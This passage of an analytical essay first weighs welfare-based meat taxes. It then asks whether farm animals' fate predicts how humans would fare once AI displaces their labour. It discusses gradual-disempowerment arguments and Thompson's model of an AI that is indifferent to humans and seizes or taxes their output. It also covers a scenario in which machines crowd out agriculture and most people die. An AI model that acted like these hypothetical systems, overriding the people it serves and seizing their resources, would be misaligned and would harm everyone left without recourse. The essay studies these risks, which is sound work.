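| Pork | 11.07 | 25.25 | 268 |
| Beef from dairy cows | 0.06 | 54.17 | – |
| Beef from beef herds | −18.86 | −13.39 | – |

*A negative figure is a subsidy. The first two columns use neuron counts as weights.*

The tax on beef from dairy cows is sensitive to the threshold because the cows live for about eight years, so a small change in the daily score adds up. Cattle from beef herds get a subsidy because their lives score as good in the model. In France these cattle typically live on pasture, according to an article about the levy in Verfassungsblog, a legal affairs site. The subsidy is therefore a poor guide to beef from feedlots.

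Oddly, the method also taxes slower-growing chickens more than ordinary ones. With a threshold of 7, the tax on a French "certified" chicken, which lives 56 days, is €83, €10 more than on an ordinary one. Espinosa and Treich assume that its pain and discomfort are each one point milder, which isn't enough to make up for a longer bad life. The Welfare Footprint Institute, by contrast, estimates that a slower-growing bird spends far less time in severe pain over its whole life. The tax would penalise a reform that the Institute's figures support, because the points reflect so little of the difference between the breeds.

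### From €14 to €8,000 a kilogram

The tax is proportional to the species weight, so it is just as uncertain. Rethink Priorities' estimates of the weight for chickens range from 0.002 to 0.869. With a threshold of 10, the tax would be between about €8 and €3,400 per kilogram of chicken.

Other methods give results just as far apart. Dusel and Wieck report that a 2023 study by Rusman and colleagues for the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals put the cost of an ordinary chicken's lost welfare at €22 per kilogram. That study also relied on neuron counts and the value of a healthy human day. Kuruc and McFadden's 2023 model implies a cost of about €4,107. They assume that a farm animal's life is as bad as that of a person living on $1 a day, when the international poverty line was $1.90.

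A simplified version of Kuruc and McFadden's reasoning shows why the figure is so high. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income and is zero at the poverty line. A day lived on $1, the level assumed for the chicken, then scores −0.64. For a shopper living on $100 a day, an extra dollar adds about 0.01, so losing about $64 would lower his welfare by as much as one day of the chicken's life lowers the total. Over 42 days, that is almost $2,700 a bird. Kuruc and McFadden call their assumption about the animals' lives rather arbitrary and offer the model mainly as a proof of principle.

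The highest figure comes from *A proposal for food retail and services* by the economist Stijn Bruers (2026), which puts the suffering of most broilers at €8,000 per kilogram of meat. Bruers has also asked 301 Belgians how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to live an animal's life during a deep sleep instead of experiencing nothing. The results depended so much on a few extreme answers that he questioned their robustness. He accepts that an €8,000 tax would end meat production at once and is politically impossible. He proposes instead that shops and caterers run their own "feebate", in which fees on some products pay for rebates on others.

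Asking the public how much animals should count doesn't narrow the range much. In a Swedish survey of 1,072 people, 49 percent said animal suffering should count as much as human suffering, and 44 percent said it should count less. Americans in an earlier survey by Lusk and Norwood equated one person's suffering with that of roughly 8,500 to 14,300 farm animals. People do seem to agree that animals should count for something, since *Fairness Judgments About Animals* (Espinosa and Treich, 2025) found strong support for valuing their welfare in its own right.

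Nearly all these figures for chicken are well above its price. But they are based on the assumption that the birds' lives are bad. Someone who agreed with Norwood that a broiler's life scores 3 on a scale from −10 to 10 would subsidise chicken, and a higher species weight would make the subsidy larger. Espinosa and Treich prove more generally, in *Animal welfare*, that giving animals more weight raises the optimal level of meat consumption if and only if their lives are worth living.

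### More hens per egg, and chicken instead of beef

A reform can improve each animal's life and still increase total suffering if more animals are then needed to produce the same amount of food. Lusk and Norwood use this argument to suggest that someone determined to eat eggs might do less harm by buying eggs laid by caged hens, since cage-free hens lay fewer eggs.

If every life involved is bad, better housing increases total suffering only when:

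animals needed in better housing / animals needed now > badness of a life now / badness of a life in better housing

Suppose an aviary needs 10 percent more hens to produce the same number of eggs, and a caged hen's life scores −8. Cages would cause less total suffering only if an aviary hen's life scored below about −7.3. On the pig farm that Schulz and Hadrich studied, grouped sows weaned fewer piglets, so the farm needed 12 percent more sows. Group housing would still reduce total suffering if it made a sow's life at least 11 percent less bad. A reform that requires more animals can therefore increase total suffering, but only if it does very little for each animal.

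Switching between species can matter more. Espinosa and Treich estimate that a French climate tax of €1.70 per kilogram on beef would lead people to eat 19.2 percent less beef, 0.8 percent more chicken and 0.9 percent more pork. Pollution would fall, but by their figures the tax would do more harm than good overall.

Most of the harm comes from having fewer beef cattle, whose lives the model counts as good, rather than from the extra chickens and pigs. Someone who thinks a calf loses nothing by never being born would leave that harm out and weigh only a small rise in chicken and pork against the environmental benefit.

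The case for subsidising beef is weak for other reasons too. Espinosa and Treich find that if the aim is to raise average rather than total welfare, meat should always be taxed as long as people are better off than farm animals. Cattle also take land from wild animals. A square kilometre of temperate mixed forest typically has about 800 breeding birds, compared with 375 in the same area of pasture. If those birds have good lives, losing them counts against beef.

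### Fewer animals or better lives

Boyle has much the same worry as Cowen about a flat tax on meat. He argues that the animals still on farms would gain nothing unless the government could return the revenue to them, which he thinks most unlikely. A German expert commission later proposed something close to that. In 2020 it suggested a levy of 40 cents per kilogram of meat to pay for better conditions on farms. That amount is a small fraction of even the lowest figures for chicken above.

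A tax can also improve treatment directly if it depends on how the animals live. With a threshold of 10, the tax on an organic French chicken is about €2, compared with €34 for an ordinary one. This would give farmers a strong reason to switch to organic, much as Cowen's tax and subsidy would. But with a threshold of 7, the tax on the organic bird rises to €53, and the bird loses most of its advantage.

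In Espinosa and Treich's model, the best policy usually combines a meat tax with a minimum welfare standard. The standard should rise until spending another euro on each animal improves its life by only a euro's worth. If a government can't tax meat and the animals' lives are bad, it should set the standard higher than that, because a higher standard also raises the price of meat and so reduces the number of animals farmed. The standard has to be enforced. Boyle reported in 2008 that New Zealand's agriculture ministry had five welfare inspectors, one for every 10 million animals.

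Dusel and Wieck worry that models that treat a fall in the number of badly kept animals as an improvement could draw attention away from how farms keep the rest. The concern is reasonable, since even a tax of €14 a kilogram is far higher than any government is likely to adopt, while many governments already set housing standards.

### What a price can decide

An uncertain price is still useful if the decision would be the same across most of the range. Using the neuron-based weight, a year of a chicken's life in perfect condition is worth about €515. Keeping a hen in an aviary instead of a cage costs roughly €5 a year, so the aviary is worth its cost if it improves her life by 1 percent of the distance between a neutral life and the best possible one. If it improves her life by a quarter of that distance, the gain is about 25 times the cost. The aviary would then still be worthwhile if a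 chicken's weight were as low as about one seven-thousandth of a person's.

Valuing a hen's losses in feed gives a much lower figure, because she can't give up more than $9.35 worth a year, which is all she has to spend. The €515 is what a year of her life would be worth at the rate a rich country uses for its own citizens. If the aim is to measure how much the cage harms her, her lack of money should not reduce the figure.

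Governments can judge welfare rules without first putting a price on the animals' losses. Dusel and Wieck note that official analyses in the European Union and Britain already describe the rules' effects on animals in words or simple counts, and often break the costs down per animal. A minister who knows that an aviary costs €5 per hen a year can judge whether a nest, a perch and room to walk are worth it. She also has to decide who should pay, because more expensive eggs take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's.

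## The argument from farm animals to humans in an AI-run economy

Most people are better placed than a hen because they earn money, usually by working. Some AI researchers think AI could end that, and that people would then be in much the same position as farm animals.

### Who makes the comparison

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It hypothesises that humans could lose influence over economies, states and cultures step by step as AI replaces them in each, without any AI system seizing power. In one of its examples, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work, most of the money would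 no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

In the worst economic outcome that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, humans resemble cattle in an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Kulveit and colleagues are comparing knowledge and influence, and don't predict that AI systems will cage people or raise them for meat.

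The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made similar comparisons for about a decade. He wrote in *Homo Deus* that the way humans treat less intelligent animals is the best available guide, though an imperfect one, to how superhuman beings might treat humans. In October 2026 he warned that "we are the cows of the future", according to IANS's *We are the cows of future* (2026). He explained that a cow knows humans exist but doesn't know that money and markets do, although her life depends on them. Israelinfo's *Юваль Ной Харари* also reports his remark that even animal rights campaigners couldn't explain a stock exchange to her. He expects AI to take over finance and administration because an AI system can follow all of a bank's transactions, which no banker can do.

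Cows fare badly in markets because they have no money to spend, not because they don't understand markets. A cow that understood beef prices would still go to slaughter. Few people understand the bond market, but shops still stock what people like because the shops want their money.

Harari also argues that no being has ever controlled a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said in The Nerve's conversation *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). This claim is about power and could be true whatever happens to people's incomes.

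Other writers use the comparison for different purposes. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI could treat humans "like we treat any other animal", bearing them no ill will but using up what they need to live. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* reports his view and separately raises the fear that AI will breed and slaughter people. The historian Jill Lepore has warned of the "factory farming of humans". *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she was describing corporate-owned machines governing people without their consent.

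A hostile review of *Homo Deus* in *spiked* (2016) objects that Harari expects humanity's successors to be inhumane only because he is a vegan who thinks humans are inhumane to animals. That is a fair complaint about predictions of what AI will be like. It has less force against the economic argument, which doesn't require anyone to be cruel, just as cages spread among farmers who had nothing against hens.

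### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out every step from farm animals to humans. A full version would go roughly like this:

1. An economy serves a being through its money, its usefulness, or the concern of those with power.
2. Farm animals had usefulness alone, and they fared badly.
3. AI could take away humans' usefulness, and then their money.
4. Concern and law will not fill the gap.

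So humans could fare badly.

The argument concludes only that the outcome "could" happen, so a critic has to show that at least one premise is false or very unlikely, not just open to doubt. The fourth premise depends on property, votes and the values of AI systems. The other three are mostly about economics, and the history of farming is directly relevant to them.

### Money, usefulness, concern and trouble

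History offers good evidence that money matters as much as the first premise implies. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people, came less from a lack of food than from price rises that left rural labourers unable to buy it. Rice went to people who could pay for it, much as grain goes to broiler sheds because people pay for chicken.

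The premise leaves out the power to cause trouble. Governments have made concessions to people who might otherwise riot, whether or not those people were useful to anyone. Farm animals have hardly any such power. A bull can kill a farmer, but a stronger gate can contain it. People can do much more damage if they organise, so the list needs a fourth entry for them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this protection too, because a state with automated police and soldiers could predict and stop unrest without worrying that its forces would refuse orders.

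A being can also do well without any economy serving it. Deer in a remote forest have no money and are of little use to anyone, but they live on what the forest provides, though they are at risk once somebody wants the forest.

### What usefulness did for farm animals

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Farm animals are a strong counterexample. The egg industry can't exist without hens, so it gives them feed, warmth and vaccines, but not room to turn around comfortably, because they lay nearly as well without it.

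The second premise is slightly too strong, since some people have also cared about farm animals. But that concern did more than the hens' usefulness to end battery cages in Europe, so the premise is right that usefulness did little to protect them.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about usefulness. He imagines an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for any government to punish. It wants zinc, which humans produce. It can take everything now, in which case people will have little reason to produce much later, or it can take a moderate share every year. It does better with the moderate share, in effect a tax, when:

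δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it can take in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, or how much next year's zinc is worth compared with this year's. If S is 100 tonnes, s is 20 and T is 60, the tax is the better choice when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, so he thinks it would be a "rational autocrat". He says the same reasoning would apply if it enslaved people, since an owner who wants output has a reason to keep his slaves productive.

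A poultry company easily passes Thompson's test. It doesn't slaughter its laying hens in their first week, because it wants their eggs, but it keeps them in cages. American slaveholders also had a long-term interest in the work of the people they enslaved, and they fed and housed them while using whips to force them to work. Thompson's model shows why a selfish ruler might not destroy a useful population, but it implies only a low minimum standard of living for that population. The minimum is higher if mistreatment greatly reduces output, as it probably does for skilled work that depends on judgement and goodwill.

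People have one advantage over hens because they can refuse to produce, while a hen can't hold back her eggs until she gets a nest. In another of Thompson's models, the AI system has only one chance to take what it wants. People respond by making just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, so the AI system has to pay in advance if it wants more. But withholding zinc works only if the AI system values it enough to wait. Otherwise, in the model, the AI system ignores the humans and they live at subsistence.

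All this assumes that people produce something of value. The argument about AI mainly concerns what happens when they don't, and farm animals can't serve as an example of that because they never stopped being useful.

### Farmed, displaced or ignored

Three quite different things can happen to a being that has no purchasing power.

| Outcome | What others want from it | Animal example | What it would mean for humans |
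|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed | Its body, or what its body makes | Broilers and laying hens | Someone breeds or keeps people for their output |
| Displaced | The land, food or energy it uses | Horses after the tractor | People can't afford what they need to live |
| Ignored | Nothing | Deer in a remote forest | People live on what they already have |

Farming is the least likely of these for humans. A broiler's body is the product, and it is ready for sale in six weeks. A person takes well over a decade to grow up, and it is hard to see what use a machine economy would have for the body. Muscle power is nearly worthless. A fit labourer can deliver about 75 watts for eight hours, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs about ten cents from the American grid, less than the price of his lunch. Something closer to farming could occur if people still had some economic use, for example while robots are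 clumsy and AI systems depend on human hands, or if companies find human attention or data valuable enough to cultivate.

Horses are a better comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over their work, it had about 3 million. The economist Wassily Leontief drew the parallel with human workers in 1983.

The number of horses and mules fell by nearly 5 percent a year. Owners sold many for slaughter, but they could have achieved much of the decline by not replacing animals that died. Horses were expensive to keep. Around 1915 they ate the crops from roughly a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could later use to feed people and other animals. Horses lost their place on farms because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, even though they could still pull a plough as well as ever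 in 1950.

The country now has between 6 and 7 million horses, mostly kept for riding and company, and many of them probably live better than cart horses did. Displacement therefore mainly reduced the number of horses, while farming produced enormous numbers of chickens with bad lives. The human population would not automatically shrink in the same way, because nobody owns people and decides how many to breed. People who lose their jobs still have to eat, so a displaced population could suffer hardship on a scale that horses mostly avoided because fewer were bred.

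*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which farming pays less, in more and more regions, than covering the land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and people protest but have no economic or political power. Most of them die within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. The paper gives no estimate of how likely this is, but the basic mechanism is ordinary. Solar developers in the United States already offer many landowners several times what a farmer would pay in rent. This doesn't cause hunger, because panels cover little land and people would pay more for food if it became scarce, which the people in the scenario have no money to do.

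Being ignored would be much better than being farmed, and people with their own land and energy might hardly notice. But as the machine economy grew, it could displace people, just as deer lose their forest once the timber or the land becomes worth the trouble of clearing it.

### Why humans don't trade with ants

People who doubt that powerful AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the likely effects of AI, thinks they have the reason wrong. Ants could do a lot of useful work for humans, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, and carrying glue into small cracks. Humans can't get this work by force, because all they can take from an ant is its dirt and a crumb of food.

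Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. She guesses that they would work for $5 a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't tell them what to do or get them to understand that they would be paid. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

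Even an unskilled creature can gain from communication. If people could tell ants to leave the kitchen or be poisoned, the ants would go, and both sides would be better off.

But communication helps people trade only if they have something to sell. Horses followed spoken commands and worked closely with humans for thousands of years, but still lost their work to tractors. Grace accepts that at some point humans will be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans if ants could communicate. People could offer to move out of the way, which has some value, but they would need somewhere to go, and an AI system would pay no more than the cost of removing them by other means.

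Her argument gives a good reason to expect some trade to continue after AI becomes powerful, because power over people doesn't make their work worthless. It gives much less reason to expect trade to continue when machines do everything more cheaply than people.

### How much useful work AI could take over

AI can already do a substantial share of some kinds of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later.

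People have not lost their usefulness yet. American unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although payrolls slipped slightly. The index covers projects that someone can finish on a computer and leaves out nursing, plumbing and most other hands-on work. A company may also use AI for many of a worker's tasks and still need the worker for the rest.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. These accounts do need AI to keep improving until it can do nearly all work, and a war, a chip shortage or a political decision could stop that. But the premise is only that AI could take away humans' usefulness. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

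Economists often answer with comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving the rest to them. Thompson's example is an AI system that could make its own zinc but would still want it from humans, because its computing power might be worth more in designing nanomachines. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If a machine that can do a person's job costs $1 an hour to build and run, no employer has reason to pay the person more than about $1 an hour for the same work. Scarce computing power keeps human wages up only as long as it is expensive to build more.

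A simple model shows how wages could fall even as the economy grows. Investors can put their money into machines that work alone or into equipment for human workers, and they choose whichever earns more. If workers receive two thirds of what they and their equipment produce, then:

wage is proportional to H^1.5 / R^0.5

In the model, H is the productivity of people working with equipment, and R is the productivity of machines working alone. If R rises a hundredfold and H stays the same, wages fall by 90 percent, because investors move their money to the machines and leave each worker with less equipment. H would have to rise about 4.6-fold to keep wages where they were. Better tools for people could do that, so low wages aren't inevitable in the model, but depend on how much each kind of technology improves.

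### Income without work

People who lose their wages could still have purchasing power if they had income from capital. If humans own all the AI companies, the profits go to humans. This weakens the step from usefulness to money in the third premise, but mainly for people who own a lot. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold around nine tenths of household-owned shares. Someone with no wages and no shares would depend on the government or on other people's generosity.

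Owners could also keep their money and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but account for a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment by raising the price of things nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose people's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, and land prices rise with the economy. People can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but a plot that cost one year's income now costs fifty.

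Duvenaud thinks AI could make life very good for the average person for a long time, as goods and services become cheap. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled often enough to run short of land or power. By then, he suggests, others might see a family on an acre of land as wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds. He admits that he cannot conclusively explain how people would end up without even a small income from what they own, given how little it would cost to support them.

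Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy as a precedent. They owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. The example supports his point about influence, but it is fairly encouraging about survival. Many aristocrats did little useful work and still lived far better than farm labourers, because the courts kept enforcing their rights to the land.

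## Whether concern or law would protect humans better than animals

The argument's last step is that neither concern nor law would protect people who had lost their usefulness and their money. Farm animals alone are weak evidence for this, because humans would enter an AI-run economy with property, votes, courts and weapons, which animals never had. People can also organise and say what is wrong, and AI companies intend their systems to serve people.

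### Rights that animals never had

A person can own a house and shares, sue anyone who takes them, and vote against a government that lets it happen. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxing AI systems may do less economic damage than taxing people, because AI systems may not want leisure and so may not work less when taxed. The revenue could support people who lost their jobs to AI.

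Kulveit and colleagues reply that such rights have been dependable because states need people. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in armies. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI systems did all this, a government could ignore its citizens and lose little. Living on state payments could even weaken people's position, because they would rely on the government for their income and no longer provide its revenue.

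Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments get most of their money from oil instead of taxes on citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments lose the incentive to look after their people, and says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The poverty claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give citizens free schooling and health care but little say in who governs them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Oil wealth therefore seems to threaten people's political power more reliably than their welfare.

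In Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce, and many of those who work in construction live in crowded dormitories. Qatari citizens do far less of the necessary work and are among the richest people in the world. Their citizenship protects them better than the builders' usefulness protects the builders. But Qatar's rulers still want their citizens' loyalty, so this example doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its people.

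Property rights might protect humans more reliably than votes. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues for letting AI systems own property and describes property rights as a stable way for many parties to coordinate. Every owner gains from a rule against theft, and each unpunished theft makes the remaining owners less secure, so AI systems that owned property under the same law as people would have a reason to uphold that law.

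History gives some reason to doubt that property law would protect humans. American slaveholders held their land securely while the law treated the people they enslaved as property, and English husbands long controlled their wives' belongings. Owners can deny property rights to a whole group and still feel that their own are safe if everyone can tell who belongs to the group, and humans would be easy to tell from AI systems. Pensioners keep their property although most no longer work, but younger voters expect to grow old and have parents they care about, and an AI system has neither reason to protect people.

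*Position* proposes passing a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. The timing is sensible, because people have the most influence over the rules while the economy still needs them. But a later government could repeal the tax once it no longer needed people's support.

### Organising and complaining

Researchers have to use experiments with doors and levers to work out what a hen wants, and campaigners must then persuade voters and companies to care. People can describe a harm on the day it happens, hire a lawyer, go on strike or form a political party. They would also be defending themselves, while farm animals depend on a few thousand full-time advocates.

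Complaints carry more weight when they come from people whom others need. As power looms spread, the weekly earnings of English handloom weavers fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. The weavers could still march and petition, but a threat to stop weaving became less effective every year. In August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting with deadly force. Most British men could not vote until 1884, when handloom weaving had almost disappeared.

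Unlike the weavers, people today would start with the vote. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI that replaces labour would reduce the incentive to care about people and make those already in power harder to remove. In the extreme scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, even the moral case for keeping humans alive has little political force.

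*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerge. Europe took decades to ban the battery cage, which suggests that correction can be slow. But the cages didn't harm the people who could have banned them sooner, and those people would surely notice their own losses faster.

People would also have to notice that they were losing influence while they could still regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a government that lets AI systems run its tax office has not given up power if it can still change their instructions or take the work back.

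### Systems built to serve people

Developers try to make AI systems helpful to people, whereas nobody designed the egg market to care for hens. Bollard reviewed the missions and principles of six leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that all of them focused on helping humans and none mentioned animals. If the developers succeed, the systems that run the economy will care about people in a way that poultry companies never cared about hens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that well-designed AI might make better decisions than selfish and fallible humans, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake.

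But many farmers and shoppers cared about hens too, and competition overrode their concern. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with AI. A company that has people check its AI systems' decisions acts more slowly, so it may lose business to a less careful rival. The economy could then drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its owner asked.

It also matters whom an AI system serves. A system loyal to its paying customers may do nothing for a person who can't pay, and one loyal to a government may help it ignore voters. Values built into AI systems would protect everyone only if developers made the systems care about people in general and the systems kept caring when it was expensive.

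AI systems might resist competitive pressure better than farmers did. If copies of one model ran many companies, they might agree on a common standard more easily than thousands of egg producers could. Voters could also impose a rule on every company, as they did with cages, and would have a stronger motive because this rule would protect the voters themselves. But the rule would have to cover foreign competitors, and governments also compete over AI.

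### Whether concern grows with wealth

An AI-run economy could be enormously rich, and some people expect wealth to bring kindness. *Animals Need Us to Be Rich* points out that Americans spent about 40 percent of their income on food a century ago and spend 10 percent now, which leaves them more to spend on better living conditions for animals. It expresses hope that wealth from AI will continue this trend.

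Wealth has so far done more to increase the number of farm animals than to protect them. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (Frontuto et al., 2025) cites figures showing that the average person ate about 23 kilograms of meat in 1961 and 43 in 2021. The human population also more than doubled, so total consumption rose nearly fivefold.

Frontuto and colleagues then tested whether consumption eventually falls as countries get richer. Using data on 79 countries from 1991 to 2018, they fitted a curve that allows for a peak:

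meat protein per person = constant + a × income − b × income² + other factors

The curve peaks when income equals a / 2b, estimated at about $43,000 a person. More than 80 percent of the countries were still below that level in 2018. Kmetkova and Scasny (2022) estimate that animal products reach their largest share of the diet at a higher income, around $81,500. Eating less meat by weight may not mean eating fewer animals if people switch from beef to chicken.

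Housing may follow a similar pattern, getting worse before it gets better as incomes rise. *Cage-free egg production and real gross domestic product per capita* (Grilo, 2025) compared 53 countries and found that the cage-free share of eggs falls with income among poorer countries and rises with income among rich ones. In its figures for 34 high-income countries, doubling income is associated with a cage-free share about 41 percentage points higher, but income explains less than a third of the variation. The decline among lower-middle-income countries is based on six countries, and the data are reliable only for the European Union, Britain and the United States.

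Richer countries also tend to have stricter animal protection laws, but wealth may not be the direct cause. Holst and Martens, in *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, compared 48 countries that an animal protection group had graded from A to G. Each additional point on a 21-point democracy scale raised a country's odds of a better grade by 44 percent, and doubling the number of animal protection groups relative to its area raised them by 91 percent. Once they accounted for democracy and civil society, income made no clear difference.

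Wealth could still help indirectly, since rich countries have many more animal protection groups and people need money to fund such groups. Groups may also open offices where the public is already sympathetic. Holst and Martens warn that their sample may be too small to detect a real effect of income, and the grades measure laws for all kinds of animals, not how farm animals live.

The evidence suggests that wealth lets people afford to act on their concern, and that concern changes farms mainly where people can vote and campaigners can organise. Bollard observes that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over. Keeping every American hen out of cages would cost about $1.5 billion a year, roughly 0.005 percent of the country's GDP, yet about half of the hens still live in cages.

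This weakens the reassurance that a very rich machine economy could support humans for almost nothing, because someone with power would still have to choose to pay. The studies also measure how humans behave as they get richer, and an AI system might not become more generous as its wealth grew.

### Aristocrats after industrialisation

People can lose relative power without becoming worse off. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment and argues that AI systems could legitimately shape the future even if they did not serve human interests. People could then have a shrinking share of the world's wealth and still live better than they do now.

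British aristocrats are the usual example. In the mid-nineteenth century, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land, according to Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*, a history text. Industrialists were overtaking them, but individual landowners suffered little materially. Their political power collapsed later. The nobility and gentry held 394 of the 652 seats in the House of Commons in 1880, but the landed interest held barely a tenth between the world wars, according to The New York Review of Books.

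British aristocrats' wealth held up for longer. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) studied what hereditary peers left when they died and found that the decline began only after the First World War. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts their average wealth at over £20 million in today's money at its peak in the early twentieth century, and about £5 million later. Some of the fall may reflect tax avoidance, and other rich people's share of wealth also shrank.

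The courts' protection of their land was only one reason aristocrats lost influence gently. Growing cities needed the food that land produced, and aristocrats controlled Parliament for most of the century in which industry overtook them. They could also invest in railways or marry into industrial families. French and Russian nobles lost the protection of the state in revolutions, and many lost their land or their lives. Even without a revolution, a large minority of Swedish nobles were no richer than the average Swede by 1900.

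People with land or shares could have a similarly gentle decline if AI systems respected their property rights and the property stayed valuable. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks they would still fall behind. Most industrial wealth came from new firms, which landowners did not own. Investors today can buy shares in every large listed company and still miss start-ups that have not gone public. Founders and managers also know more than their investors, so they can keep some of the gains. One reader replied to the essay that loyal AI systems would solve this by giving human owners managers who were as capable as anyone else's and worked only for them.

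Most people live on wages, though, so their position is closer to that of the handloom weavers than that of the aristocrats. The average peer remained rich after losing about three quarters of his wealth, while a weaver who lost three fifths of his earnings had little to fall back on.

Groups that lose their economic power seldom keep their political power for long. A reader of *Give AIs a stake in the future* commented that groups which lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the example of kings who once held absolute power and became figureheads. Modern monarchs still live in palaces, but parliaments decide how much to pay them. People could live well under a similar arrangement, as long as whoever paid for them wanted to continue.

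### What the animal case predicts

| Claim about humans | Does the animal case support it? | Condition it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Markets would neglect people who can't pay | Yes | People have no income from work, property or the state |
| Scattered goodwill would not protect them | Yes | Being kind costs money, and no rule binds every competitor |
| Great wealth would not guarantee good treatment | Yes | Those with power don't have to share it |
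| Help would go first to people whose problems are visible and cheap to solve | Yes | People depend on others to campaign for them |
| People would lose their votes and property | No, because animals had none to lose | Governments and courts stop needing people or obeying them |
| AI systems would not care about people | No | Developers fail to give them lasting concern for people |
| Someone would breed and confine people | No, because farming depends on products from animals' bodies | Human bodies or labour become worth the cost of keeping people |
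| People would be poor or unhappy if they lost influence | No, because animals never had influence | Nobody protects people's income and rights afterwards |

The animal case supports predictions about what happens after people have lost their income and influence, but it gives little information about how likely they are to lose either.

Factory farming is also only one case, and people who make the comparison chose it because it went badly. It shows that a rich society with many kind people can treat billions of useful beings badly for decades, but not how often that happens. Many pets live well although they have no money, votes or property. In all these cases, the stronger party was human, and the weaker party had no part in designing the stronger one.
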